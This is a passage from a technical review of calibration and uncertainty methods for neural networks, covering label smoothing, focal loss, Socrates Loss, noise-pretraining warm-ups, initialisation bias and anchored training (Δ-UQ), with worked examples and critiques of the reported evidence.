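The target itself isn't to blame, because smoothing shrinks all target probabilities in the same way and keeps their order. The damage comes from the gradient, in regions where the network fits the data imperfectly. Xia and colleagues subtract the cross-entropy gradient from the label-smoothing gradient for the largest logit, the one that belongs to the predicted class:

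$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{LS}}}{\partial z_{\max}} - \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_{\max}} = \varepsilon\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

$P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. With 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a prediction that is 90% likely to be right gets an extra downward push of 0.09, and one that is 30% likely to be right gets 0.03. Smoothing therefore pushes down harder on predictions that are more likely to be right. The trained networks were consistent with this. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed network had larger top logits on its mistakes than on its correct predictions, while the cross-entropy network showed hardly any difference.

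Unfamiliar inputs make the problem worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and examined the most confident 10% of each network's answers, or 9,088 answers. The network trained with cross-entropy and no smoothing made 168 errors among them. Smoothing of 0.1 raised that to 470 and smoothing of 0.3 to 905, and most of the added errors were sketches. Label smoothing is so common in ImageNet recipes that papers often don't mention it, and a downloaded pretrained classifier may have this problem without its users knowing.

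The remedy requires no retraining. The top logit still carries information about errors, which can be used by subtracting the mean from the logits, dividing them by their norm and ranking answers by the largest result. With three classes, the logits (4, 1, −5) and (6, 3, −9) both give a confidence of 0.95. Dividing by the norm reduces the top logit to 0.62 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, so the second answer ranks as less certain despite its larger raw logit. This method recovered most of the ranking quality that smoothed networks had lost, but did little for cross-entropy networks, whose top logits hold no such extra information. Not every training method harms the ranking. NeSCal detected wrong answers better than cross-entropy in all five image settings that Horowitz and Gal tried.

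### Other architectures and an "unknown" class

Training methods that improve calibration on one network often fail to do so on another. Xie and colleagues tested margin-based label smoothing, which penalises only logit gaps beyond a fixed margin, on CIFAR-100 and measured an ECE of 8.62% with ResNet-50 and 2.38% with DenseNet-121. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports ImageNet results for MDCA, a penalty that matches average class probabilities to class frequencies. MDCA barely changed the ECE of a ResNet-50, from 3.65% to 3.58%, but raised that of a vision transformer from 5.62% to 10.79%. A refined form of temperature scaling brought both networks to about 0.5%. EUA-Cal was steadier than most training methods, with an ECE between 0.89% and 1.72% on CIFAR-100 across five image networks.

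Results for focal loss also vary. Its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 1.77% with Xie and colleagues' ResNet-50, but Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues measured 7.48% with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and 6.49% with ResNet-110. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, its accuracy over five runs averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 42 points, so some runs failed to learn.

Their alternative, Socrates Loss, keeps the focal factor and gives the network one extra output for an "unknown" class:

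$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\bigl[\,t\,\log p_y + \beta\,(1-t)\,\log p_{\text{unknown}}\bigr]$$

The target $t$ is a running average of the network's own past probabilities for the correct class, so an example that stays difficult keeps a low $t$. The factor $\beta$ is the largest probability of any wrong class minus $p_{\text{unknown}}$, with a floor of zero. If the correct class has 0.5, the strongest wrong class 0.3 and "unknown" 0.1, then $\beta = 0.2$, and training shifts some probability to "unknown". Once "unknown" is more probable than every wrong class, the extra term is zero. When a network trained this way is uncertain, the remaining probability should go to "unknown" rather than to a wrong class.

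On CIFAR-100, Socrates Loss had an ECE of 3.45% with VGG-16 and 2.86% with ResNet-110, less than half that of focal loss, at similar accuracy. It did worse with a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, where its predictions were underconfident. Its ECE there was 5.30% at 91.8% accuracy, while a competing method had an ECE of 0.64% at 92.5% accuracy.

Temperature scaling did not improve the networks trained with Socrates Loss. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to temperature scaling being designed for overconfidence. But a temperature below 1 raises confidence, as it did for the underconfident ConvNeXt, so that can't be the whole explanation. A correction with a separate scale for each class helped in most cases, which suggests that some classes were overconfident and others underconfident. A single temperature can't fix both.

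## Training on random noise before real data

Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, train a network on random noise with random labels until it gives every class about the same probability, and only then train it on real images. This changes the network's starting point, whereas label smoothing, focal loss and EUA-Cal change how it learns from real data. The idea comes from the developing brain, where neurons fire spontaneously before birth, without sensory input.

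The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. KAIST, the South Korean university behind the research, suggests in its press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026) that random initialisation, the usual practice of starting from random weights, may be a fundamental cause of overconfidence. It also links overconfidence to hallucination in generative AI.

### What a network can learn from noise

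Each pixel value of a noise image is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each image gets one of the ten labels at random. Every training step uses new images and new labels, so there is nothing to memorise, and the image never helps to predict the label. The best the network can do is to ignore the image and give each class a probability of 1/10. Averaging the cross-entropy over the random labels makes this precise:

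$$\mathbb{E}[L] = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k \;\ge\; \log K$$

The average loss is smallest only when every $p_k$ is $1/K$. With ten classes, this minimum is log 10, or about 2.30. A network that gives one class 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each has an average loss of 4.15, but it is right one time in ten, as is a network with uniform outputs. The loss can therefore fall during the warm-up while accuracy stays at chance, as Cheon and Paik observed, entirely because confidence falls. On average, training on random labels is equivalent to label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 1$.

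After the warm-up, the network trains on real data with ordinary hard labels, and the loss rewards high confidence as much as it would without the warm-up. Any lasting benefit must therefore come from the network's weights at the end of the warm-up.

### Tests on small image classifiers

Cheon and Paik began with a toy network with two inputs, ten hidden units and two classes, so they could plot its confidence over the whole input plane. Before any training, the confidence was uneven and often high. After the warm-up, it was close to 0.5 everywhere.

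The image classifiers in the preprint are fully connected networks with two to six layers and 256 units per hidden layer. Before any training, they favoured some classes over others on noise images (P < 0.001), but after the warm-up they had no detectable preference (P = 0.429). Their confidence also fell to near chance on real images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although they had not yet trained on any. The warm-up on Gaussian noise therefore seems to lower confidence in general, not just on noise.

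The main comparison used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for training, with ten networks per group. The warmed-up networks had a lower ECE (P < 0.001), a lower test loss and higher accuracy. Ordinary networks were overconfident on average, while the warmed-up networks' average gap between confidence and accuracy did not differ significantly from zero (P = 0.131). Since higher accuracy can reduce ECE by itself, Cheon and Paik also compared the two groups at points in training where their accuracy was equal. The warmed-up networks were still better calibrated, both at those points and after training had converged.

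They then varied the networks' depth and the number of training images, from 500 to 32,000. Ordinary networks were worse calibrated when they were deeper or had fewer training images, and the warm-up helped most in those conditions. It also helped under feedback alignment, a learning rule that sends errors backwards through fixed random weights and is meant to be closer to biology.

The preprint reports these results as p-values in its text and shows the effect sizes only in its graphs. With ten networks per group, P < 0.001 means that the warmed-up network had the lower ECE in at least 90% of the possible pairings. The difference is therefore very consistent, but the same p-value could result from ECE falling by half a point or by twenty.

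After training on CIFAR-10, the warmed-up network was less confident on the unfamiliar house numbers of SVHN (P < 0.001). But that test compared 10,000 confidence values from each network, so a warmed-up network that was less confident in only 51.5% of random pairings would pass it. The AUROC result is better evidence, though it covers only one pair of datasets. Over ten networks per group, confidence separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 better after a warm-up (P < 0.001), an improvement that temperature scaling could hardly have achieved.

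Cheon and Paik compare the warm-up only with ordinary training, not with ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. The evaluation of EUA-Cal lacked the same comparison. Fitting a single temperature might remove most of the difference in ECE.

### Overconfidence before any training

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) confirmed in *Initial Guessing Bias* that untrained networks can be strongly biased. They gave photographs of cats and dogs to small untrained convolutional networks. Networks with ReLU units and max pooling usually put almost every image in the same class, while those with tanh units and average pooling usually split the images about evenly. Random weights alone therefore don't produce the bias. It also depends on the network's design and on how the data are scaled. Depth strengthens the bias but doesn't create it.

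ReLU units can cause this bias. They output zero or a positive number, so a hidden layer's average output is positive and hardly depends on the image. The last layer's random weights turn that average into a fixed advantage for one class. Adding an offset to the ReLU greatly reduces the bias.

In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) found that an untrained ResNet-50 gave one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes an average probability close to 1. This is overconfidence as well as bias. A network could be biased without being overconfident if it favoured one class on every image with a probability of only 0.11.

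With cross-entropy, the bias faded within the first pass through the data, as the average probability of every class moved to about 0.1. Accuracy rose afterwards. Ordinary training thus begins with its own warm-up on real images. The bias has to fade first because a biased network can't be accurate. If a ten-class network puts 90% of a balanced dataset in one class, at most 20% of its answers can be right.

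So the causal claim depends on whether the initial overconfidence still affects the network after it has disappeared. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the initial logits directly. Larger initial logits delayed the start of learning roughly in proportion to their size, but had little effect on final test accuracy unless they were very large. In a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the variance of the final logits also hardly depended on the size of the initial ones. Logit variance is only a rough stand-in for confidence, but these results are evidence against a lasting effect in larger networks with plenty of data.

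Two earlier results also fit poorly with the idea that initialisation is the main cause of overconfidence. ECE often reaches its minimum early in training and rises later, whereas overconfidence inherited from initialisation should be worst at the start. Hekler and colleagues also found that recent ConvNeXt models were underconfident, even though these models too had started from random weights.

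The initial bias may well last longer in a small experiment. With 1,000 images, a network sees the same examples repeatedly while it corrects this bias, and may begin to memorise them before it finishes. Cheon and Paik also used low learning rates, between 0.00001 and 0.0001, which tend to keep the weights closer to their starting values. A longer-lasting bias would explain why the warm-up helped most on small datasets. Testing this would require a long run on a dataset like ImageNet, with ECE measured throughout.

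*Slumbering to Precision* (2026) describes a "sleep" phase that doesn't depend on the network's starting point. After training, the network receives noise that follows the statistics of its training inputs, and a rule based on which units are active together adjusts the weights without labels. This also lowered ECE, and it can act on overconfidence that develops late in training.

### Starting the last layer at zero

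A much simpler way to start at chance is to set all the weights and biases of the last layer to zero. Every logit is then zero, and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$ for any input. *Learn Faster and Forget Slower via Fast and Stable Task Adaptation* (2020) does nearly this when adapting a network to a new task, and compares the effect to that of an extremely high softmax temperature.

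*Continuous Diffusion for Mixed-Type Tabular Data* (2023) sets the last layer's weights to zero and its biases to the logarithms of the class frequencies, so the network initially predicts each class at its base rate. For a disease that 5% of patients have, the initial probability is 0.05. A noise warm-up with uniformly random labels would start it at 0.5, which is badly calibrated. Drawing the labels at their true frequencies should fix this.

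Would a zero last layer do as well as the warm-up? The preprint doesn't test it, and the answer would settle much of the causal question. Both methods remove the initial overconfidence, but they leave the hidden layers in different states. The error signal that reaches the last hidden layer is

$$W^{\top}(p - t)$$

where $W$ is the weight matrix of the last layer, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $t$ the target. When $W$ is zero, so is the signal, and the first training step changes only the last layer. A noise warm-up changes every layer before the first real image arrives. If the two gave the same final ECE, low initial confidence would be the likely explanation, and nobody would need the noise. If the warm-up did better, the credit would go to whatever it does to the hidden layers, and the explanation in terms of confidence would be incomplete.

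Starting with small logits may also make networks generalise less well to shifted data. In *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), networks with smaller initial logits ended up with more compressed internal representations and did worse on shifted data, even when their ordinary accuracy was comparable. This is some evidence that the starting point can have lasting effects, though not the one Cheon and Paik hope for. Their SVHN test doesn't measure performance on shifted data, because recognising that an image is unfamiliar is a different task from classifying it correctly.

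### Comparison with ordinary pretraining

Most practitioners with only 1,000 images would start from a network that someone else had trained on a large image collection. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) measured how this affects calibration. They trained a wide ResNet on a shrunken version of ImageNet, fine-tuned it on each target dataset, and compared it with the same architecture trained from scratch. Their calibration error is the same average gap as ECE, with bins that adapt to the predictions.

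| Dataset | Calibration error: from scratch | Calibration error: pretrained | AUROC: from scratch | AUROC: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 1.2% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3% | 2.5% | 69.4% | 83.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0% | 2.9% | 71.8% | 73.9% |

These gains are large. The AUROC is an average over several kinds of anomaly, including textures, scenes and noise. The choice of pretraining images mattered little, since pretraining on photographs of places instead of ImageNet gave nearly the same calibration on CIFAR-10.

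However, the networks trained from scratch ran for 100 epochs, while fine-tuning took 10 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on Tiny ImageNet, at a low learning rate. A short run leaves less time for the logits to grow, so some of the improvement in calibration may come from stopping early. Temperature scaling still helped a little after pretraining. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the root-mean-square calibration error from 4.15% to 3.55%.

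Nobody appears to have compared the noise warm-up with ordinary pretraining on the same task. The evidence for pretraining is stronger because it comes from a larger network trained on full datasets and includes effect sizes. But the warm-up takes far less compute and needs no images. It would be most useful where no related dataset exists, such as for readings from an unusual sensor.

A warm-up on noise has less to fix in a pretrained network, because only the new last layer is random. Francazi and colleagues found, however, that a random last layer alone can produce a guessing bias. Setting that layer to zero would remove the bias, while training the whole network on noise could damage the pretrained features.

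### The claims about hallucination

KAIST says that high confidence in an untrained network can lead to hallucination, and it expects the method to apply to the initialisation of nearly all deep learning models. The preprint's evidence comes from small classifiers with at most ten classes. In it, Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they tested no language models, but they are confident that the results will carry over because language models also output probability distributions.

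That argument is weak because models can share an output format without being overconfident for the same reason. Language models usually start with small random weights, so their first predictions are already close to uniform over the vocabulary. They then train on an enormous amount of text, which makes them very different from a deep network trained on 1,000 examples.

Direct evidence also indicates that much of language models' overconfidence arises later, during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) finds overconfidence in a range of models post-trained from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It corrects these models using the confidence of the original pretrained model, which would make little sense if that model had inherited the same problem from its random weights. In MIT EECS's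 *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, the doctoral student Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration, making models both more capable and more overconfident. A warm-up before pretraining would come too early to prevent this damage.

A perfectly calibrated language model can still produce false statements. If it writes as plain fact every answer to which it assigns a probability of 0.6, 40% of those statements will be false.

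## Anchored training: estimating uncertainty with one network

Label smoothing, focal loss and the noise warm-up change how confident a network is, but they don't measure epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from missing data. Deep ensembles measure it through the disagreement between their networks. However, each network needs its own training run, and *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) used ten networks. Anchored training is meant to produce similar disagreement with a single network by presenting each input relative to many different reference samples.

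### Same starting weights, shifted data

Anchored training grew out of an odd finding about ensembles. In *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022) gave every network in an ensemble the same initial weights and varied the data instead. For each network, they subtracted a random training sample $c$ from all the inputs and left the labels unchanged.

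Networks trained on inputs shifted by different constants came out slightly different, even though shifting the inputs removes no information. For example, speed minus 30 km/h contains the same information about braking distance as speed does. The networks' predictions differed most where data were missing. In a one-dimensional example with 20 training points and 20 networks, the predictions stayed close together near the points and spread out in the gaps.

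Thiagarajan and colleagues call this an anchor ensemble, which is easy to confuse with the "anchored ensembles" that Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*. In that method the anchor is a set of weights, not a data sample. Each network starts from its own random weights $\theta_0$, and the loss includes a penalty proportional to $\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ that keeps the trained weights $\theta$ close to $\theta_0$. The penalty keeps the networks from all converging to similar solutions. The method still requires several networks, and it leaves their inputs unchanged.

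### Why a shift changes what the network learns

Thiagarajan and colleagues explain the disagreement with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a tool for analysing very wide networks. When a training step corrects the output on one input, the outputs on other inputs move too. The kernel $K(x, x')$ measures how strongly two inputs are coupled in this way. It is the inner product of two gradients, which describe how the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ respond to changes in the weights. If the network is infinitely wide, the loss is squared error and the learning rate is close to zero, the kernel stays fixed during training and the trained network has a closed form:

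$$f(x) = f_0(x) - K_{xX}\,K_{XX}^{-1}\,\bigl(f_0(X) - Y\bigr)$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained network, $X$ the training inputs and $Y$ their labels. The final prediction is the initial one minus a weighted sum of the initial errors on the training data, and the kernel sets the weights.

For a simple two-layer network with ReLU units and inputs of length 1, Thiagarajan and colleagues use the kernel

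$$K(x, x') = \frac{u}{2\pi}\,(\pi - \arccos u), \qquad u = x \cdot x'$$

where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs as seen from the origin. Subtracting a constant moves the origin. Distances between inputs stay the same, but angles don't. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their kernel value is 0. Subtracting $c = (-1, 0)$ turns them into (2, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart, and after rescaling to length 1 their kernel value is about 0.27. Two inputs that had no influence on each other in training now do.

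To isolate the effect of $c$, Thiagarajan and colleagues rewrite the inner product of two shifted inputs:

$$(x-c)\cdot(x'-c) = x\cdot x' - c\cdot(x + x' - c)$$

Replacing the arccosine with a first-order Taylor expansion splits the kernel into the original $K$ and a correction that depends on $c$. The prediction likewise splits into a fixed part and a part that varies with $c$. Here the initial weights are fixed and the variation comes from the shift, whereas in a deep ensemble it comes from the random initial weights.

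The derivation relies on several approximations. Real networks have finite width and ordinary learning rates, and image classifiers train on cross-entropy, not squared error. The derivation also treats the shifted inputs as having length 1, which they generally don't. Finally, it uses a first-order expansion, which is accurate for small changes, but a reference can lie as far from the origin as any other training sample. These approximations affect the split more than the basic conclusion, because the angles change with the origin whether or not the approximations hold.

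The closed form partly supports the claim that disagreement is largest where data are missing. At a training input it returns the training label exactly, whatever the kernel, so every network in the ensemble must agree there. Elsewhere the prediction depends on the kernel, so the networks can differ. The formula does not imply that the differences grow with distance from the data, and the evidence for that is experimental.

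### One network in place of twenty

Training twenty networks on shifted data saves nothing over a deep ensemble. So Thiagarajan and colleagues train one network on all the shifts at once, a method they call Δ-UQ (Δ for the residual, UQ for uncertainty quantification). The residual $x - c$ isn't enough by itself, since a residual of 3 could mean an input of 5 with reference 2 or an input of 12 with reference 9. The network therefore receives the reference as well:

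$$x \;\rightarrow\; (c,\; x - c)$$

A colour image has three channels, so the first layer must accept six to take both the reference and the difference between the input and the reference. In a ResNet-50 this adds 9,408 weights to a network of about 25 million. Each training step shuffles a copy of the batch to supply the references, subtracts them from the inputs, joins each difference to its reference, and applies the usual loss with the original labels. The published code, *Scripts and demo for Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering* (2022), does this with a short wrapper around an existing network and keeps the same loss and settings.

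An input is paired with a new reference nearly every time it appears in training, but its label stays the same, so the loss pushes the network to give the same answer for every reference. Separately trained networks don't have this constraint, and Thiagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that Δ-UQ gives up some of the ensemble's diversity. The kernel argument roughly carries over, because the inner product of two pairs that share a reference is $x \cdot x' - c \cdot (x + x' - 2c)$, which is almost the same as the expression for shifted data. In the one-dimensional example, the single network's uncertainty closely followed the ensemble's.

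At inference, the network answers the same input with $K$ references drawn from the training data. The mean is the prediction and the standard deviation is the uncertainty:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(c_k,\, x - c_k) \qquad\qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(f(c_k,\, x - c_k) - \mu(x)\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose a network has learned to double numbers from training inputs between 0 and 10. For the input 5, the references 2, 4 and 9 give the reference–residual pairs (2, 3), (4, 1) and (9, −4). The network was trained on many similar pairs, and it predicts 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0, with a mean of 10.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. For the input 30, the same references give (2, 28), (4, 26) and (9, 21). No residual in training was larger than 10, so the network has to extrapolate, and its prediction changes with the reference. If it predicts 52, 61 and 70, the mean is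 61 and the standard deviation is 9.

Thiagarajan and colleagues find that 10 to 20 references are usually enough. Each one requires a forward pass, so ten references take twice as much computation per prediction as an ensemble of five. Anchoring does need less training and storage than the ensemble.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Nothing in the loss guarantees any disagreement. The first layer computes $W_1 c + W_2 (x - c)$. If training happened to make $W_1$ and $W_2$ equal, the reference would cancel and leave $W_1 x$, and the network would be an ordinary one that gives the same answer for every reference, however strange the input. Its training loss could be just as low. Δ-UQ therefore depends on training ending somewhere else, at a solution where the reference cancels well near the data and badly away from it. (Relying on the residual alone is a separate danger, a shortcut that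 later work on anchored training tries to block.)

Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2021) had made a similar point in *△-UQ*, the first version of the method. They describe the network as implicitly recovering $x$ from the pair, with errors where the training data are sparse, and note that perfect recovery would leave no uncertainty. This guided their choice of the residual. They compared three ways of encoding the input, using decision trees on standard test functions. When the model received the reference and the plain input, it could predict without using the reference, and its uncertainty hardly tracked its errors. On the two-dimensional Griewank function, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.10. With the residual, it rose to 0.49 at the same accuracy. Subtracting two references raised it to 0.51 but made the predictions slightly worse.

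Decision trees have no gradients and no tangent kernel, so the kernel argument can't be the whole explanation, though the effect in non-neural models is mixed. Anirudh and Thiagarajan also tested random forests on nine regression datasets with 200 training samples each. They write that Δ-UQ gave the better uncertainty estimates in all cases, but in their reported results its estimates correlated best with the errors on only four of the nine datasets. A small ensemble of forests did best on two, and DEUP, which trains a separate model to predict the errors, did best on three.

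It is also unclear what kind of uncertainty the disagreement measures. The 2021 version calls it total uncertainty, and in a toy problem it was high where classes overlapped despite plenty of data, which indicates aleatoric uncertainty. The 2022 version calls it epistemic, and in a one-dimensional regression it shrank almost to zero as the training set grew from 5 points to 200. The same estimate can fit both descriptions in different problems. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested a broad range of uncertainty methods on ImageNet in 2024 and found none that provided separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in practice, so I would treat "epistemic" here as describing what the method aims to measure.

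### A separate temperature for every input

For classification, Thiagarajan and colleagues use the disagreement to correct the network's confidence. They average the standard deviation of the logits over all classes, rescale the result to a value $\bar\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and multiply the mean logits by $1 - \bar\sigma$. This is temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input:

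$$T(x) = \frac{1}{1 - \bar\sigma(x)}$$

With two classes and mean logits of 4 and 1, an input with $\bar\sigma = 0$ keeps its confidence of 0.95. At $\bar\sigma = 0.9$, the temperature is 10 and the confidence drops to 0.57. As with a single temperature, the predicted class stays the same, but this correction can change how inputs rank by confidence even with only two classes.

The temperature is never below 1, so the correction can only lower confidence. This suits an overconfident ResNet, but it would worsen calibration on ordinary images for the underconfident ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues measured.

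The rescaling subtracts the smallest uncertainty and divides by the range, but Thiagarajan and colleagues do not specify which images supply the minimum and maximum. If the limits come from the test set, an image's confidence depends on which other images are tested with it. Suppose three test images have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle one gets $\bar\sigma = 0.5$ and a temperature of 2. Adding a fourth image with an uncertainty of 2.2 changes these values to $\bar\sigma = 0.1$ and 1.11. A user with a single image could not compute its confidence at all. Taking the limits from clean held-out images would avoid both problems, but the uncertainties of corrupted images could then exceed the maximum and would need a cap.

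### Calibration on corrupted images

The main calibration test uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on 16 corruptions from ImageNet-C at severity 5, the highest. On clean images, the anchored network matched the ordinary one at 76.1% accuracy, while a deep ensemble reached 78.1%. On the corrupted images, all three were right only about a fifth of the time.

The closest competitor is SVI-AvUC, from Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*. It learns a probability distribution for every weight and adds a penalty for answers that are certain but wrong, or right but uncertain. Averaged over the corruptions, the scores were (lower is better):

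| Method | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.194 | 5.234 | 0.964 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.160 | 5.091 | 0.945 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.088 | 4.604 | 0.888 |
| SVI-AvUC | 0.054 | 4.707 | 0.900 |
| Anchored network, all-zero reference | 0.130 | 4.832 | 0.926 |
| Anchored network, mean over references | 0.110 | 4.516 | 0.903 |
| Anchored network, mean scaled by uncertainty | 0.044 | 4.352 | 0.887 |

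The full method's ECE is half the ensemble's. The two are level on the Brier score, and the full method's advantage in NLL comes mostly from the worst corruptions. On the median corruption, the NLL was 4.617 for Δ-UQ and 4.624 for the ensemble.

The last three rows break down the total ECE improvement of 0.150. Anchored training with an all-zero reference at inference accounts for 0.064, averaging over references for 0.020, and scaling by the uncertainty for 0.066. Some of the 0.064 may have other causes, since the anchored network trained for longer than usual (120 epochs) and with altered references, described below. Without the scaling, the anchored network has a higher ECE than the ensemble. Although an ensemble also produces a standard deviation, Thiagarajan and colleagues did not scale its logits in the same way, so of the two, only the anchored network has this correction in the table.

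The experiments also omit a simpler check, which is to replace $\bar\sigma$ with its average. The ordinary network is badly overconfident on these images, so lowering every confidence by the same amount would also reduce ECE. The check would show how much of the gain depends on identifying which images are uncertain. The ImageNet results cover only severity 5, so they don't show whether the scaling makes the network underconfident on clean images.

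A second test, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 and five random seeds, does cover clean images and all five severities. Thiagarajan and colleagues again report that the anchored network was better calibrated than deep ensembles. The ensemble was more accurate on clean images (93.4% against 92.3%), but the anchored network was more accurate at severity 5 (56.2% against 52.4%).

### Detecting blurred images

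If disagreement reflects missing data, it should also reveal unusual inputs. Thiagarajan and colleagues tested this on a benchmark from Krishnan and Tickoo, in which the normal inputs are clean ImageNet images and the outliers are the same images with heavy Gaussian blur. With ten references, the standard deviation alone gave an AUROC of 97.49%, compared with 95.49% for a deep ensemble, 96.38% for Monte Carlo dropout and 93.36% for an ordinary network.

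Their text also states that Δ-UQ outperforms SVI-AvUC, but their results table omits that method, and Krishnan and Tickoo had measured 97.60% for it, slightly more than Δ-UQ's score. The comparison with ensembles is also uneven, because Krishnan and Tickoo scored the baselines by the entropy of the average prediction, which mixes both kinds of uncertainty, whereas Δ-UQ was scored by disagreement alone. These figures don't show how well the ensemble would have done if it had also been scored by disagreement.

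Training and test overlap in a more awkward way. For images, Thiagarajan and colleagues found that Δ-UQ works better if training sometimes alters the reference, giving the network $(\mathcal{T}(c),\, x - c)$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is a random crop, flip, colour change or blur. They do this in every tenth batch. Doing it more often hurt the predictions, and doing it less often made the uncertainties slightly worse. Training therefore included blurred references, and the test then used blur as the outlier. The calibration test has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its 16 corruptions include Gaussian blur and changes in brightness and contrast.

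The overlap is only partial, because the blur affected the reference in training but affects the input in the test. The alterations also help when the outliers have nothing to do with blur, as Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) found in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used the disagreement as a temperature for each input. When the detector was set to accept 95% of normal images, it also accepted 50.7% of SVHN house-number images with unaltered references, about 6.5% with colour changes and blur, and about 5% with the full set of alterations. Using 2 references worked about as well as using 20.

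This result supports the full recipe but not the basic idea. An ordinary network's confidence failed to reject 48.5% of the house numbers in the same setting, so anchoring without altered references was no better than no anchoring. Altering the reference may help because it spoils the trivial solution with equal weights, in which the network simply sums the two halves. Adding $\mathcal{T}(c)$ to $x - c$ gives a disturbed version of $x$, so such a network has to classify damaged images. The alteration is therefore also a form of data augmentation, and a fair comparison would give an ordinary network similarly disturbed inputs.

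With the alterations, the detector did well on most of the other datasets tested. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC averaged 97.0% over six kinds of outlier, compared with 91.9% for the energy score, a common measure computed from the logits. With CIFAR-100, the averages were 87.3% and 79.6%, though the detector did worse than the energy score on textures.

### Searching for a maximum with few evaluations

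Uncertainty estimates are also useful for choosing experiments. Suppose an engineer wants the design with the highest strength, and each test is expensive. Bayesian optimisation fits a model to the tests done so far and picks the design with the highest expected improvement over the best result. A design scores well if its predicted strength is high or the prediction is very uncertain. If the model underestimates its uncertainty, the search stops exploring and can get stuck on a mediocre design.

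Thiagarajan and colleagues ran this procedure on 20 standard test problems with one to eight input variables. Each search started from 5 or 10 evaluated points and added 25 or 50 more, one at a time. They scored each method by the area under the curve of the best value found so far, which is higher when a method finds good values early, and averaged over 25 runs per problem. Δ-UQ came first on all 20. The average ranks of the others were 2.95 for deep ensembles of five networks, 3.0 for Monte Carlo dropout, 3.8 for Gaussian processes (the classic model for this task) and 4.1 for Bayesian neural networks. The margins were small on easy problems, such as the two-dimensional Camel function, where Δ-UQ scored 0.89 and dropout 0.86. They were larger in eight dimensions, where Δ-UQ scored 0.36 on the Ackley function and the ensemble 0.11.

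This is the most convincing of the 2022 experiments, because it uses neither altered references nor the rescaling to $\bar\sigma$. Small datasets may suit the method particularly well, since 10 points provide 100 pairs of input and reference. The method's advantage was less clear on nine ordinary regression datasets, where it had the best average rank by NLL (2.0, against 2.44 for the next method) but the lowest NLL on only three.

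The optimisation results also don't fit the kernel argument well. Thiagarajan and colleagues point out that shifting the data makes no difference if the kernel is shift-invariant, as it is when the inputs first pass through sine and cosine functions. Yet every neural network in these tests received sinusoidal embeddings of its inputs, and Δ-UQ still produced useful disagreement. This may be because Δ-UQ gives each training input its own reference, so the references don't cancel when the kernel compares two inputs.

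The Gaussian process may have been a weak baseline. On the Booth function, a smooth quadratic that should suit it, it scored only 0.39 against 0.79 for Δ-UQ. In the 2021 version, which used fewer functions and a different set-up, its results were much closer to those of Δ-UQ. The best values found on Booth, where the maximum is 0, averaged −0.13 for the Gaussian process and −0.08 for Δ-UQ. On the two-dimensional Ackley function, the Gaussian process did better, with −0.09 against −0.14.

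## How anchored training can learn a shortcut, and how masking counters it

An anchored network needs both the reference and the residual to determine the input. *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a network can learn a shortcut, classifying images from the residual alone. The paper's remedy, reference masking, replaces the reference with zeros in some batches and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. Masking does raise accuracy on corrupted images, but the evidence that it does so by blocking the shortcut is much weaker.

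### Ten thousand times more references

Anchored training can take its references from the whole training set or from a small part of it. Earlier work recommended the whole set, on the theory that more varied references lead to a better network. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with reference sets of 5, 50, 500, 2,500, 5,000 and 50,000 images (the entire training set), keeping all other settings fixed. They measured average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, using one random reference per test image.

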